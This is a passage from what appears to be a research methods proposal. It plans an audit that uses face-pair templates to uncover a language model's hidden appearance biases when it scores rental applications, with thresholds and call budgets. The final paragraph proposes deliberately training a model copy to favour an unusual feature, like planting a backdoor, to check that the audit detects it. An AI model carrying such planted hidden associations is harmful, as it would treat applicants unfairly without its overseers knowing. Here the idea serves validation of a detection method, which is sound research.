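| Simulate responders that choose at random | 0 | At most 5% of simulations produce a candidate feature |
| Show 5,000 pairs from the first generator, using five wordings | 5,000 | The model picks the face with more of the feature in over 52.4% or under 47.6% of pairs |
| Show 5,000 pairs from a second generator | 5,000 | The effect is significant in the same direction |
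| Show 1,000 held-out pairs in both orders | 2,000 | The template closes at least half the gap between chance and the best possible accuracy |
| Show 500 pairs that differ only in the feature, under each of three instructions | 1,500 | The direction stays the same |
| Run the competing tests | 5,000 | They don't find the feature |
| Score 2,200 rental applications, each with two faces | 4,400 | The effect on scores exceeds 0.10 standard deviations |

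The total is 22,900 calls for one candidate feature, slightly more than Cherep and colleagues used for each adjective and model.

The 52.4% threshold corrects for testing 64 sliders. With 5,000 random choices, the share for any slider has a standard error of 0.71 percentage points, and keeping the combined false-positive rate at 5% requires a difference from 50% of about 3.4 standard errors. Like infoVal, the threshold only detects consistency, so the simulations should also include responders that always choose the brighter or sharper picture.

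With five wordings, each gets 1,000 pairs. If wording makes no difference, templates from different wordings should correlate at about 0.83 for the noisy judge described above and 0.91 for a perfectly consistent one. Much lower correlations would mean that the template depends on how the question is worded. Before interpreting any feature, the researchers also need people to rate what its slider changes.

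The held-out pairs show how much of the model's behaviour the template explains. If a linear judge with Gaussian noise picks the same face in both orders with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

then its true template predicts a single choice with probability 1/2 + arcsin(√ρ)/π, where ρ is the share of the variation in its judgements that comes from the faces. A model that repeats 80% of its choices has ρ ≈ 0.81, so the best possible accuracy is about 86%. Half the gap between 50% and 86% is 18 points, which sets the criterion at 68%. A lower score would suggest that combinations of features, or something the sliders don't capture, drive many of the choices.

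For a fair comparison, the competing tests' 5,000 calls could cover written descriptions of reliable tenants, stories about them, word associations, and pairs of faces that differ in age, gender, ethnicity, expression or glasses. A separate team should list the features these tests reveal before seeing the template. People who don't know which method produced which feature can then judge whether any of the listed features match those in the template.

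In the rental task, the model scores each application twice in separate conversations, with two faces that differ only in the candidate feature. The prompt doesn't mention appearance or trustworthiness. Half of the applications contain full references and income records, and the other half contain very little information, because an association may matter only when other evidence is limited.

The limit of 0.10 standard deviations comes from Abdullah X. If the true effect is zero, an audit with 1,100 applications of each kind has about a 90% chance of confirming that the effect is within the limit, even when the difference between an application's two scores has the same standard deviation as the scores themselves. The template's prediction succeeds only if the whole 95% interval for at least one kind of application lies beyond 0.10 in the predicted direction. An interval that crosses the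 limit is inconclusive.

Finally, the researchers should train a copy of an open-weight model to favour an unusual feature, much as Borji and Lin planted small marks in a digit classifier's training data, and then run the audit on that copy. The feature should vary in the stimuli but be missing from the competing tests' lists. If the audit misses this planted association, its failure to find others is very little evidence that they are absent.
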